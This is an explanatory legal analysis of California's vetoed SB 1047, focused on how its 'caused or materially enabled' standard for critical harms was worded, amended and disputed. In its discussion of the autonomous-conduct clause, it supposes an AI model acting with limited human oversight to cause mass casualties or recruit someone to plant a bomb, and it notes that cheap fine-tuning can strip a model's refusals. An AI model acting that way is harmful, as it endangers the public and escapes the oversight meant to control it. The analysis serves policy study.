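# The "caused or materially enabled" harm standard in California's SB 1047 and the dispute over its breadth

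## What was SB 1047, and whom would it have bound?

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have put safety duties on the companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models. Its full title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the day. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, so it never took effect and no court had to interpret it.

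Much of the dispute over SB 1047 was about the phrase "caused or materially enabled" in its definition of "critical harm". The bill's duties concerned a short list of catastrophes, which counted as critical harms only if an AI model had caused or materially enabled them. Opponents feared that a developer would be held responsible for almost anything a stranger did with its model. Supporters replied that the bill covered only extreme cases, with mass deaths or enormous damage.

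*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, lists ten amended versions between March and August. The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly, California's lower house, passed the final text by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 the next day. (The Los Angeles Times, in *AI safety bill passes California Legislature*, gave the Assembly vote as 41 to 9, which differs from the final record.) Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He then convened a group of experts, and Wiener carried a successor, SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), described as much narrower.

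In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and a "sponsor" is an outside group that promotes it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk; Economic Security California Action, an economic policy group; and Encode Justice, a youth organisation working on AI policy. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, lists nineteen organisations opposed to the bill. They included the California Chamber of Commerce, the technology trade groups TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, but no developer of frontier models.

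By September, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all working to stop the bill, as Kohler (2024) recounts in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. They mainly argued that the law should target harmful uses of models, not how companies build them. OpenAI added that weapons and national security were a federal matter. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned of damage to open development and academic research. Two members of Congress from California, Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, also objected, Lofgren because she thought the science of AI safety was too immature to legislate on. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who share a Turing Award for their work on deep learning, supported the bill, as did Elon Musk. Anthropic, a developer that the bill would have regulated, asked for amendments, got some of them, and then gave what Kohler calls measured support. Its chief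 executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the Los Angeles Times was careful not to call the letter an endorsement.

### Covered models and their developers

The bill would have determined which models it covered by the size of their training runs. Training a model means adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numerical parameters it contains, through an enormous number of arithmetic operations. The total number of operations, called the training "compute", is a rough guide to how capable the finished model will be.

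The California Legislature's enrolled *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and at a compute cost above $100 million. The developer would reasonably assess that cost using average cloud prices on the day training began. A model made by further training an existing covered model also qualified if the additional training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency was to set the two compute thresholds by regulation, but it could not change the dollar thresholds, which would only have been adjusted for inflation. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that if the cost of a 10^26 run fell below $100 million, dangerous models of that size would fall outside the law until the legislature acted again.

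The "developer" was whoever carried out the initial training of a covered model, or further trained an existing one past the second threshold. Individuals, companies and non-profits could be developers, but government bodies could not. A hospital that built a triage tool on another firm's model would not have qualified, nor would a start-up that spent a few thousand dollars customising that model. An earlier draft had defined the developer as anyone who created, owned or was otherwise responsible for a model, with a series of exceptions. The committee narrowed the definition so that the duties would fall on people able to carry them out.

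When the Assembly voted, this described no publicly known model at all. In June 2024 the committee put the most advanced systems at roughly a tenth of the compute threshold, and it thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, could cause a critical harm. The gap closed within months. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's use of computing, identified Grok-3, which Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its records above 10^26 operations. The institute's table of large models gives these figures:

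| Model | Epoch AI's estimate of training operations | Share of the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | about a fifth |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | about two thirds |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | one and a half times |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | more than four times |

Grok 4 would also be covered. Its training run used about 5 × 10^26 operations, the largest that Epoch AI lists as known. Outsiders can therefore name Grok-3 and Grok 4 as models that would be covered today. Claude Opus 4 is probably a third, though the institute's estimate of its training compute ranges from half to twice the threshold.

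That short list is almost certainly an undercount, because developers seldom publish their training compute and the table ends around the middle of 2025. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026). At that pace, a developer at a tenth of the threshold in June 2024 would have crossed it by the end of 2025. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about thirty such models by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of ten and a high scenario of eighty. The cost condition would probably have exempted few of them, at least for now, since Encode Justice estimated that a training run of this size would cost $100 million or more.

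SB 53 kept SB 1047's computing threshold of 10^26 operations and put its heavier duties on firms with revenue above $500 million. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, counted only three models within those limits when it wrote about the law. Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimated that five to eight companies fell under it and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. SB 1047 had no revenue test, so it would also have bound a well-funded laboratory with little or no revenue.

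### The harms and the duties

The enrolled bill had four kinds of critical harm, subject to three exclusions:

1. Someone makes or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties.
2. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure (a power grid, say) cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, where a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them.
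3. A model acting with little human oversight causes mass casualties or damage on that scale, by conduct that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it: one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.
4. Some other grave harm to public safety occurs that is comparable in severity to the first three.

Under the bill, before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol describing its precautions and tests. The developer also had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol. Before putting the model to use or releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk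 of critical harm remained, the bill forbade release. The developer had to send the state Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance and report safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year. The Attorney General could sue over any violation for an injunction or damages, but could seek fines for breach of the safety duties only if a violation had led to death, injury, or loss of property, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. Fines could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for a later one, or $10 million and $30 million if the compute cost $100 million.

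SB 1047 would also have bound a few parties besides developers. Firms that rent out very large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model, and ask whether the customer meant to train one. Auditors would have faced fines for misstatements. The bill would also have barred developers and their contractors from silencing or punishing employees who took safety concerns to the authorities.

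The committee thought these requirements "not onerous", since they broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that developers already claimed to follow. The Chamber of Commerce called the requirements vague and in places technically infeasible. Both were describing the June version, which differed from the final text in several ways, including the standard of care.

### Some terms that the dispute relies on

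Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on additional data, to specialise it or change how it behaves. It can be very cheap. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared a leaked figure for GPT-4's original training, 13 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to shift after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee calculated as about 200,000 tokens. That is a ratio of 65 million to one. The committee warned that the leaked figure might be unreliable, but the gap would still be huge if the figure were wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred. Someone with very little money can therefore alter a model that was very expensive to make, including by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

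How much this worries a developer depends on who holds the weights. A company that keeps them on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The committee saw advantages to both approaches, since outside experts can examine an open model but bad actors can more easily alter one. Developers cannot recall copies of an open-weight model, so the bill's shutdown duty covered only models that the developer still controlled.

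Much of the argument over "materially enabled" is about whether the law should consider the part a model played in a harm or the difference it made. Suppose a poisoner gets a recipe from a chatbot, and the same recipe is in any university library. The chatbot plainly played a part in the crime, but a counterfactual comparison, which compares what happened with what would have happened or been possible without the model, may show that it made almost no difference, because the poisoner would have gone to the library.

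Uplift is the improvement in a person's ability to do a task when a model helps, measured against a stated baseline without the model. An uplift figure means little unless the reader knows what resources the comparison group had. In a hypothetical test, if 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure using only an internet search, and 15 of 100 complete it using a model as well, the uplift is five percentage points. If the first group had no internet access and only two succeeded, the same model would show an uplift of 13 points.

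Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, is the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. A developer could meet this standard even if a disaster happened. Under the California Legislature's final text, a court was to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. The ban on release did not mention care and instead depended on whether an unreasonable risk existed.

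### Why the link between model and harm mattered

Most of these duties depended on what it means for a model to cause or materially enable a harm. A developer's protocol had to guard against an unreasonable risk of this. The developer had to test for the risk, put safeguards in place to prevent the harm, and withhold the model if too much of the risk remained. It also had to assess the risk in its yearly statement to the Attorney General, and it had to report an incident only if the incident had made a critical harm more likely. The ability to shut a model down and the identity checks at computing clusters were about the only substantial requirements that a developer or cluster operator could have met without interpreting the standard.

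A general-purpose model will help with nearly anything, and one of its millions of users may be planning an attack and ask it to translate a manual or tidy up some code. If such help counted as materially enabling a critical harm, every capable model would carry some risk of doing so, and its developer would have to persuade a court that the risk was reasonable. If the model had to supply something the attacker could not have got elsewhere, far fewer models would have posed that risk, and perhaps none of those on sale in 2024. The Chamber of Commerce was concerned about the broader reading, and told the committee that developers would be liable for "failing to foresee and block any harmful use of their models by others".

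## What did "caused or materially enabled" cover, word by word?

Section 22602(g) of the enrolled bill defines critical harm, so whether the Chamber of Commerce had read the bill correctly depends first on that section.

### The opening words

The definition's opening words limited critical harm to listed harms "caused or materially enabled by a covered model or covered model derivative". Either was enough. A model that runs a chemical plant's valves and opens the wrong ones has caused the leak. A chatbot that gives a poisoner a recipe may have enabled the poisoning without causing it by itself. Enabling is the harder idea because the harm also depends on what a person does with the model's help.

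The word "materially" qualified only "enabled" and excluded trivial help. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, a commentary in favour of the bill, took the phrase to mean "a significant contribution, providing the means for the thing to occur", and added that the help had to be counterfactually important. His reading is sensible, but the opening words don't mention a counterfactual, and a court could have read them differently.

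The opening words also refer to the model, not the developer, so a harm qualified if any covered model had caused or materially enabled it, no matter who built the model. Derivatives counted too, including an exact copy running on a stranger's computer. The definition mentions the developer only in its last exclusion.

### The limits inside each harm

The weapons clause applied only if the creation or use of the weapon resulted in mass casualties, so a plot that the police stopped in time would not have qualified, however much a model had helped. A radiological device that closed a port for years and cost billions of dollars but hurt nobody would not have qualified either, because the clause had no alternative measure in dollars, though the open category might have covered it. The clause put no limit on the kind of help, which could be a recipe, a list of suppliers or advice on avoiding detection.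 For weapons, only the opening words and the exclusions could separate real assistance from incidental assistance.

The cyberattack clause was much narrower, because it covered only attacks that a model carried out itself or provided "precise instructions" for. A list of commands for breaking into one named utility's control system meets that test, but a general lesson on how ransomware works does not. Computer code is harder to classify. If a model writes malicious software and a criminal runs it, the software consists of precise instructions to a machine, but a developer could have argued that the clause meant instructions to an attacker.

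The bill defined critical infrastructure as assets, systems and networks, "physical or virtual", whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. Mowshowitz thought this covered basically anything economically important, which slightly overstates its breadth. A hospital network or a payment system would probably have counted, but a chain of cinemas would not, even if an attack cost it $500 million.

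The clause on a model acting on its own required human oversight to be "limited" rather than absent, so a developer could not have escaped it by having an employee glance at a daily summary. The model's conduct also had to result in death, serious injury, or damage to or loss of property, and it had to be something that would be a crime of at least gross negligence if a human did it. That excluded ordinary mistakes. The clause would not have covered a hospital system that sent out the wrong medicine because of an obscure bug, since a human who made the same mistake would have been careless at worst. Soliciting or aiding a crime was enough, so a model that recruited someone to plant a bomb would have been covered.

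Some crimes require intent, and it is far from clear that a model has intentions. The June draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed avoided this problem by referring to a hypothetical human "with the requisite mental state". The enrolled bill dropped those words. A court would presumably have read the clause as if they were still there, since otherwise it could hardly ever apply.

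The clause on cyberattacks calls the model that acts "a model", the clause on autonomous conduct calls it "an artificial intelligence model", and neither requires it to be a covered model. Read literally, the harm would qualify even if a small model carried out the attack, as long as a covered model had materially enabled the harm, for instance by writing the small model's code.

The open category covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" of "comparable severity" to the harms in the other categories. It listed no weapons, targets or crimes. A physical attack on a dam, planned with a model's help, would fit it well because the attack could drown many people without involving a listed weapon, hacking or a model acting alone.

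Critics read the bill's open category of harms more broadly. In the comments on the copy of *Guide to SB 1047* posted to LessWrong, a discussion forum with a strong interest in AI risk, one reader imagined a governor who takes offence at a political image from a chatbot, calls it a threat to democracy and asks the Attorney General to shut the model down. Another replied that the bill was specific about weapons of mass destruction, mass casualties and $500 million of damage. The first reader correctly pointed out that the open category is not specific. But the example is a poor one, because severity comparable to mass casualties is a high bar, and courts commonly read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it. When pressed to bet, the first reader predicted only that the state's new Board of Frontier Models would issue guidance on misinformation, which would not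 have been binding under the bill.

### The three exclusions

The definition had three exclusions, and a harm that fell under any of them did not count even if a covered model had materially enabled it. Readers could easily miss these exclusions. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), an American law firm, repeated the four harms almost word for word in its summary of the bill but left out all three exclusions.

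The public-information exclusion left out harms based on information from a covered model if that information was "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". For example, if a model gave a poisoner the toxic dose of a common pesticide, and that dose was printed on the label, the poisoning would not have been a critical harm, however many people it killed. According to the sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the exclusion meant the bill covered "only marginal risks" and not weapon recipes that anyone could find with a search engine.

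The exception for publicly accessible information covers only information that a model outputs, so it doesn't apply when a model carries out an attack itself, even if a person could have done the same thing unaided. It also depends on what an "ordinary person" can get. A commenter on *My Takes on SB 1047*, a LessWrong post by a supporter of the bill, argued that this left developers exposed to liability over a great deal of public information, because the ordinary person of tort law knows that ice makes roads slippery but knows very little about computers. Another commenter replied that the test was what such a person could access, not what they knew, and that existing AI models already made nearly all published knowledge accessible.

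The second commenter had the stronger argument, since "accessible" does not mean "known". But "accessible" is hard to apply when a model changes how information is presented. Anyone can download a free journal article, though few can understand it. If a model explains the article in plain words, it is unclear whether it has output the same information or something new. It is also unclear when a model gathers scattered facts and organizes them into a usable form. SB 53, as the same Assembly committee described it in 2025, addresses this by requiring that the information be public "in a substantially similar form", wording that SB 1047 lacked.

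One reader of the LessWrong guide wanted a much wider exclusion, at least for cyberattacks, that would cover anything a human expert could supply. The reader reasoned that experts already write computer viruses, so a model should be free to write them too. The exclusion in the enrolled text was much narrower because it depended on what an ordinary person could get, and an ordinary person cannot usually get a working virus from an expert.

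The end of the exclusion limited it to information available from "sources other than a covered model or covered model derivative." This wording looks like a response to the committee's complaint in June that the draft took no account of information that was online only because another advanced AI had produced it. It stopped a developer from excusing its model by pointing to a rival's model of the same size. But it may not have solved the committee's problem, since a web page is a source other than a covered model even if a covered model wrote the page.

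Read literally, the bill also treated an AI model below its thresholds as a permitted source. Mowshowitz noted in August 2024 that this included every existing model. If a later covered model gave detailed instructions for a dangerous procedure, and a free model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations gave ordinary users the same instructions, the exclusion would apply. It would seem to apply even if the smaller model had learned the instructions from a covered model's answers, because the bill counted only copies of a covered model as derivatives, and a separately trained model is not a copy. The exclusion would have covered more harms as small models improved. SB 53 closed this gap by accepting only sources "other than a foundation model", the industry's term for a general-purpose model trained on broad data.

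The bill also did not specify when the information had to be accessible. A method might be secret when a developer releases its model but public a year later, when somebody uses it in an attack. A court looking back at the attack would probably have applied the exclusion, but the developer could not have counted on that when deciding whether to release the model.

The combined-software exclusion applied when a covered model was combined with other software. A harm did not count if the model "did not materially contribute to the other software's ability" to cause it. Suppose a gang has a program that can shut down a power grid, and connects a covered model to it to translate its menus for members. If the gang then causes a blackout with the combined software, the blackout is not a critical harm, because the attack program was just as destructive without the model.

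This wording fits less well when the danger lies in the model. If a model plans an attack and carries it out through an ordinary web browser, it has in a sense contributed to the browser's ability to do harm, because a browser can't attack anything on its own. A court would very likely have taken that view, but the drafters evidently had the opposite case in mind, where the danger lies in the other software.

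The developer-conduct exclusion removed harms that did not come about through "the developer's creation, storage, use, or release" of a covered model or derivative. This shifted the inquiry from the model to the developer's conduct. The sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gave the example of a bad actor who modifies a safe model to make it highly dangerous. It said the developer has not materially enabled the harm if the bad actor could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch and access to the developer's model did not help him. The section-by-section summary said that judges would often ask whether the developer's act was a but-for cause, meaning whether the malicious actor would have caused the harm without it.

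"Storage" presumably covers the theft of a model's weights from a badly guarded server, and "release" covers open-weight publication. "Creation" is a problem because a developer has to create a model before anyone can misuse it. On that reasoning, the exclusion would hardly ever remove a harm that a covered model had materially enabled. It has a real effect only if the comparison is with what the attacker could have done by other means. The sponsors made that comparison, but the text did not spell it out.

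Mowshowitz went further and concluded that the harm had to result from the developer's failure to take reasonable care. But the exclusion lists four kinds of act without distinguishing careful ones from careless ones. Carelessness mattered under the bill's duties, which are separate from the definition.

### Undefined words and a link stated twice

Section 22602 defined fifteen terms, among them "person" and "model weight". It defined neither "materially" nor "mass casualties".

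The bill did not define "mass casualties," which could have meant ten deaths or a thousand, and the word "casualties" often includes the injured. This ambiguity could have decided a case involving weapons, for which the bill set no alternative dollar threshold. Where there was a dollar threshold, the bill did not define "damage." If a cyberattack destroyed $50 million of equipment and the victim's shares then fell by $2 billion, whether the harm met the threshold could depend on whether the fall counted. SB 53 specifies that a loss in the value of equity is not damage to property.

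As for "materially", *My Takes on SB 1047* offers a scale. Its author had checked the basic concepts with a law professor whom one of the sponsors had recommended, and applied them to a terrorist who uses a model to make a biological weapon:

- The model gives the same advice as Google. This does not count.
- The model halves the cost. This probably does not count, because a determined terrorist would pay double.
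- The model cuts the cost by a factor of a hundred. This probably counts.
- The model gives advice that no human expert would give, because the experts all have scruples. This probably counts too.

The judgements are reasonable, but developers could not tell from the definition where the threshold was between two and a hundred.

Other parts of the bill gave some guidance on the undefined words, but it was mixed. Section 7 required the bill to be construed liberally "to effectuate its purposes", which favours a broad reading in doubtful cases. The Legislature's findings at the head of the bill describe the danger as "novel threats to public safety and security", which suggests a narrower reading that excludes help anyone could already get from a library.

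The duties also repeated part of the definition. The bill defined a critical harm as one that a covered model had caused or materially enabled, and the duties concerned the risk of "causing or materially enabling a critical harm". Read together, they required a developer to guard against materially enabling a harm that a covered model had materially enabled. In most of the bill the repetition is clumsy but harmless, because both conditions are met whenever a developer's own covered model materially enables an attack.

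The testing duty left out the word "materially". A developer's protocol had to include a procedure for evaluating whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of "causing or enabling" a critical harm. The omission makes no difference when only one model is involved, because a harm must be caused or materially enabled by a covered model to count as critical, but it may matter when two are involved. For example, an attacker might get the essential instructions from Company A's covered model and have Company B's covered model translate them. The attack is a critical harm because A's model materially enabled it. B's model also enabled it, but not materially. Read literally, the bill required B to test for that kind of minor help, although B's duty to install safeguards did not extend to it.

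The omission of "materially" was probably a slip. The sponsors' section-by-section summary is also inconsistent, defining a critical harm as one "caused or enabled" by a model but using "caused or materially enabled" a few lines later. Still, the people who designed a developer's tests would have worked from the clause without "materially".

### From a disaster to a critical harm

Applying the definition comes down to four questions, which are best taken in this order:

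1. Is the harm of a listed kind, including any special limits in that clause?
2. Is it grave enough?
3. Did a covered model or a derivative cause or materially enable it?
4. Does any exclusion apply?

A harm is critical only if the answer is yes to the first three and no to the last.

Suppose an extortion gang attacks a Californian electricity company. One gang member uses a paid account with a covered model to translate the ransom note. The model also explains a control software flaw that the manufacturer has already described in a public notice, and writes commands, fitted to this company's network, for getting from the office computers to the control room. The power is out for nine days, three people die, and the losses come to $700 million.

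The grid is critical infrastructure and the commands are clearly precise instructions, so the harm is of a listed kind. The translation alone would not have been enough. Three deaths hardly count as mass casualties, so whether the harm is grave enough depends on the dollar amount of the damage. If $400 million of the total is business that shops and factories lost during the outage, the developer will argue that only the other $300 million is damage and that the harm falls short of the threshold.

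Whether the model materially enabled the attack depends mostly on what the gang could have done without it. If its members had tried and failed for a year before they asked the model, the help was material on any reading. It probably was not material if their best hacker would have found the same route in a weekend.

The public-information exclusion covers the explanation of the flaw, because the manufacturer's notice is public. It does not cover the commands, which are not in any notice or on any website, unless a free model below the thresholds would have written equally good ones for anyone who asked. In that case the exclusion applies on its face, and there is no critical harm. The combined-software exclusion does not help the developer if the gang typed its questions into the model and did the rest by hand. The developer-conduct exclusion probably fails as well, because the company released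 the model to paying customers and the gang got its commands through that release. The developer would have a better argument if the gang had another way of getting the commands.

If every answer goes against the developer, the blackout is a critical harm. The Attorney General would still have had to show that the developer breached one of its duties, for example by failing to take reasonable care over its safeguards.

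## How did the wording change between February and August 2024?

SB 1047's drafters rewrote the link between model and harm twice, in June and August 2024. California publishes each version of a bill as a "print", and LegiScan's bill-tracking page *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve prints of SB 1047, from the introduced bill of 7 February to the enrolled bill of 3 September. The table shows the prints relevant to this link.

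| Print | Link between model and harm | Exclusions | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | A "hazardous capability": someone could use the model to enable a harm "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model | None | Early design |
| 5 June | The same, but compared with having no covered model except exempt ones | None | Apparently, to treat exempt models as harmless |
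| 20 June | Harms "caused or enabled" by a covered model or derivative | Publicly accessible information | The Assembly privacy committee feared that the comparison would excuse harms that someone could have done by simpler means |
| 19 August (very probably) | Harms "caused or materially enabled" | Public information, if an ordinary person could reasonably get it; harms not due to the developer's conduct | The sponsors wanted to follow ordinary injury law and to clarify what counted as public |
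| 22 August | The same | The same two, plus the combined-software exclusion, which may be older | None given |

### Hazardous capability

In the spring, the bill used the term "hazardous capability" to link a model to a harm, and had no phrase like "caused or materially enabled". The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version summarised the term as a covered model's ability to help someone bring about a listed harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model.

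To apply the test, an evaluator would have compared how difficult the same attack would be with and without the model. Suppose a trained chemist could make a nerve agent from published sources in two years, or in three months with a model's help. Most people would call the task significantly more difficult without the model, but not if the model saved only two weeks. The definition did not set a numerical threshold or specify whose difficulty mattered, although help that saves a chemist two weeks might determine whether a novice succeeds at all. But it did state the comparison explicitly, while the final version left readers to infer it.

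The comparison was with a world without covered models. If two companies both sold models that could design the same weapon, neither could excuse its own model by pointing to the other's, because the weapon would have been much harder to make without any covered model. The last words of the final public-information exclusion have a similar effect, because under them information available only from other covered models does not count as public.

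The early definition was very broad in that it counted a capability even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to bring it out. A developer therefore could not rely on a model's refusals if an expert could remove them with further training.

Most of the early bill depended on this test. In March, a developer who could reasonably exclude the possibility that a model had a hazardous capability, or might come close to having one, could make a "positive safety determination" and avoid many of the bill's duties. Later prints called this a "limited duty exemption". Without it, the developer could not train or release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that someone might use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The harm therefore had to result from a hazardous capability, so it was not enough that an attacker had also used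 the model for something trivial.

The drafters evidently expected juries to apply the test too. The March version of the bill would have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, whose tasks included drafting jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a model's hazardous capability.

The Senate passed the bill in May with the comparison intact. The California Legislature's print of 5 June changed it to require that a harm be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption". Exempt models, which their developers had judged safe, therefore counted among the resources an attacker would have had anyway, as libraries and search engines already did.

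This narrowed the standard a little, since a better-equipped attacker gains less from any one model. In theory it could have narrowed it a great deal. If each new model helped an attacker slightly more than the last exempt one, no single increase might be significant, so each developer in turn could claim the exemption while the total help became very large. An exempt model was also supposed to stay well short of a hazardous capability, but that safeguard used the same moving baseline. The wording lasted only fifteen days, so its effect was never tested.

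### The robot and the knife

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the comparison left a gap. Its analysis for the 18 June hearing gave the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The robot's maker could have used a knife instead, so the harm might not have been significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model, and the developer might have escaped liability. The committee therefore dropped the comparison and redefined critical harm as a listed harm "caused or enabled" by a covered model or derivative.

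The example has three weaknesses. The comparison applied to enabling a harm "in a way" that would be much harder without a covered model, and having a robot stab people is very hard without software to run it. One person with a knife would also struggle to kill as many people as the bill required. Finally, the 5 June version of the bill covered a model acting on its own only if it caused at least $500 million in damage, so a robot that killed fifty people would have to fall under the open category in any case.

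But the committee was right that the comparison worked badly for models acting on their own. When a person misuses a model, it makes sense to consider how else he could have reached his goal. If a model acts on its own, there may be nobody who wanted the harm. In that case, it doesn't matter that a person could have done the same thing with a knife, because without the model no one would have. The committee could have kept the comparison for weapons and cyberattacks with a human behind them, where it worked well, but it removed it from all four categories.

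The committee wanted to abolish the limited duty exemption, which would also remove the main use of the term "hazardous capability": deciding who qualified for one. Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the hearing, including the removal of the exemption, according to a transcript published by CalMatters, a non-profit news organisation. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records that the committee approved the bill by 8 votes to none. The next version of the bill followed on 20 June.

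The same amendments changed the list of harms, in both directions:

- Mass casualties became an alternative to $500 million of damage for cyberattacks and for models acting on their own. This widened both categories.
- "Grave threats" in the open category became "grave harms", so a danger that never led to harm no longer qualified.
- A model acting on its own had to do something that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it. The print of 5 June had accepted any violation of the Penal Code, California's criminal statute, that hurt someone, damaged property or amounted to theft.

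By 22 August, the drafters had replaced the felony rule with the final text's larger class of crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

### Two months of "caused or enabled"

The bill required the loosest link between a model and a harm from 20 June until the August amendments, when it covered harms "caused or enabled" by a model. "Caused" was new. The committee wanted it to cover a model that acts on its own, as in the robot example, because such a model isn't enabling anyone. "Enabled" was already in the bill, but the spring version applied only to harms that would have been significantly more difficult to cause without the model. Without that comparison, the bill set no minimum for how much a model had to contribute to a harm it "enabled".

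Suppose a gang has written a program to shut down a power grid, and a covered model tidies the code, a job one of the gang could have done in an afternoon. That help would not have counted under the March wording, but from 20 June it did, at least on a literal reading, because the gang used the tidied code in the attack and the definition did not exclude minor help. A court might have read a minimum into the definition, but a developer could hardly have relied on that.

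The committee's analysis included the Chamber of Commerce's complaint about liability for other people's misuse, so the Chamber presumably wrote it while the comparison was still in the bill. The complaint fitted the 20 June text much better than the version the Chamber had read.

The committee replaced the comparison with an exclusion for harms based on publicly accessible information, which gave developers much less protection. The comparison would have let a developer cite any substitute for its model, such as a textbook, a hired expert or an ordinary hacking tool, but the exclusion let it cite only public information. The exclusion would not have applied to the gang's tidied code, which was not on any website, even though the model had made almost no difference.

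The committee called the fix imperfect and compared its effect to Section 230, the 1996 federal law that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. The comparison fits well when a model repeats a published passage nearly verbatim, since the developer is then in much the same position as a site that hosts the passage. It is weaker when the model selects and combines material from many sources, because a website does not normally rewrite its users' posts into a plan. The committee got Wiener to promise to keep refining the bill's terms.

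The duties also did not quite match the new definition. According to the committee's summary, a developer's protocol had to guard against an unreasonable risk of "causing or enabling" a critical harm, but the assessment before release covered only whether the model was reasonably capable of "causing" one. The final text added "or materially enabling" to the assessment, which on paper gave developers more to assess.

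### The August amendments

The Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 9 votes to 1 on 2 July, and another version was published the next day. The next change to the link between model and harm that the sponsors explained came in August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, described the changes in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which said an updated text would follow within days. The next version of the bill was published on 19 August.

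Calvin described the word "materially" and the developer-conduct exclusion as part of the new amendments, so both almost certainly entered the definition in the 19 August print. The 22 August print removed nothing from the definition, and the enrolled bill repeated it word for word, so the wording was probably final by 19 August. The public-information exclusion dates from June, but the requirement that an ordinary person could get the information was new in August.

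The combined-software exclusion is harder to date. It was in the bill by 22 August, but Calvin's overview does not mention it, so it may have been added with the rest on 19 August or as early as 3 July. The final limit on cyberattacks is equally hard to date. The committee's June version covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure whatever kind of help the model gave. By 22 August the provision was substantially narrower, covering only attacks that the model carried out itself or gave precise instructions for.

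Calvin presented the new link as a clarification. He argued that ordinary tort law (the law of compensation for injuries) would already clear the developer of liability in his example, where a bad actor alters a safe model but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. The sponsors did not intend to override that rule.

Changing "enabled" to "materially enabled" substantively narrowed the June text. Tidying a gang's code would have counted under the earlier wording but not under the new one.

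The example would seldom apply, though, because covered models cost so much to train that very few bad actors could "just as easily" build one themselves. It might apply if the dangerous model they could build was small and specialised.

In a likelier, intermediate case, the attacker could not have built a model himself but could have downloaded a rival company's model of about the same ability. The developer's model helped him a great deal compared with having no model, but gave him no advantage over the rival's. The overview does not address this case, and the final definition does not clearly settle it. The spring wording did settle it, because the availability of the rival's model did not excuse the developer if both were covered models.

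The "ordinary person" amendment widened the standard by narrowing the exclusion for publicly accessible information. Calvin explained that information did not count as public if only people with highly specialised skills could access it. His example was an expert synthesising obscure virology papers to assemble and release a biological weapon, which would be a critical harm. Under the June wording, a developer could have argued that its model had revealed nothing new because all the papers were publicly accessible.

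That example relies on a strained reading of "accessible", since the papers are easy to download. A better argument for the sponsors is that the finished plan is itself information and is not available anywhere else. But that argument would also have worked under the June wording, so the amendment may have changed less than the overview suggests.

The drafters seem to have added "materially" wherever the bill dealt with enabling a critical harm, but to have missed two places, the testing duty and a clause on setting new compute thresholds. The threshold clause still referred to "risks of causing or enabling critical harms". There is no obvious reason for a different standard in that clause, which makes it more likely that the omission from the testing duty was also a slip.

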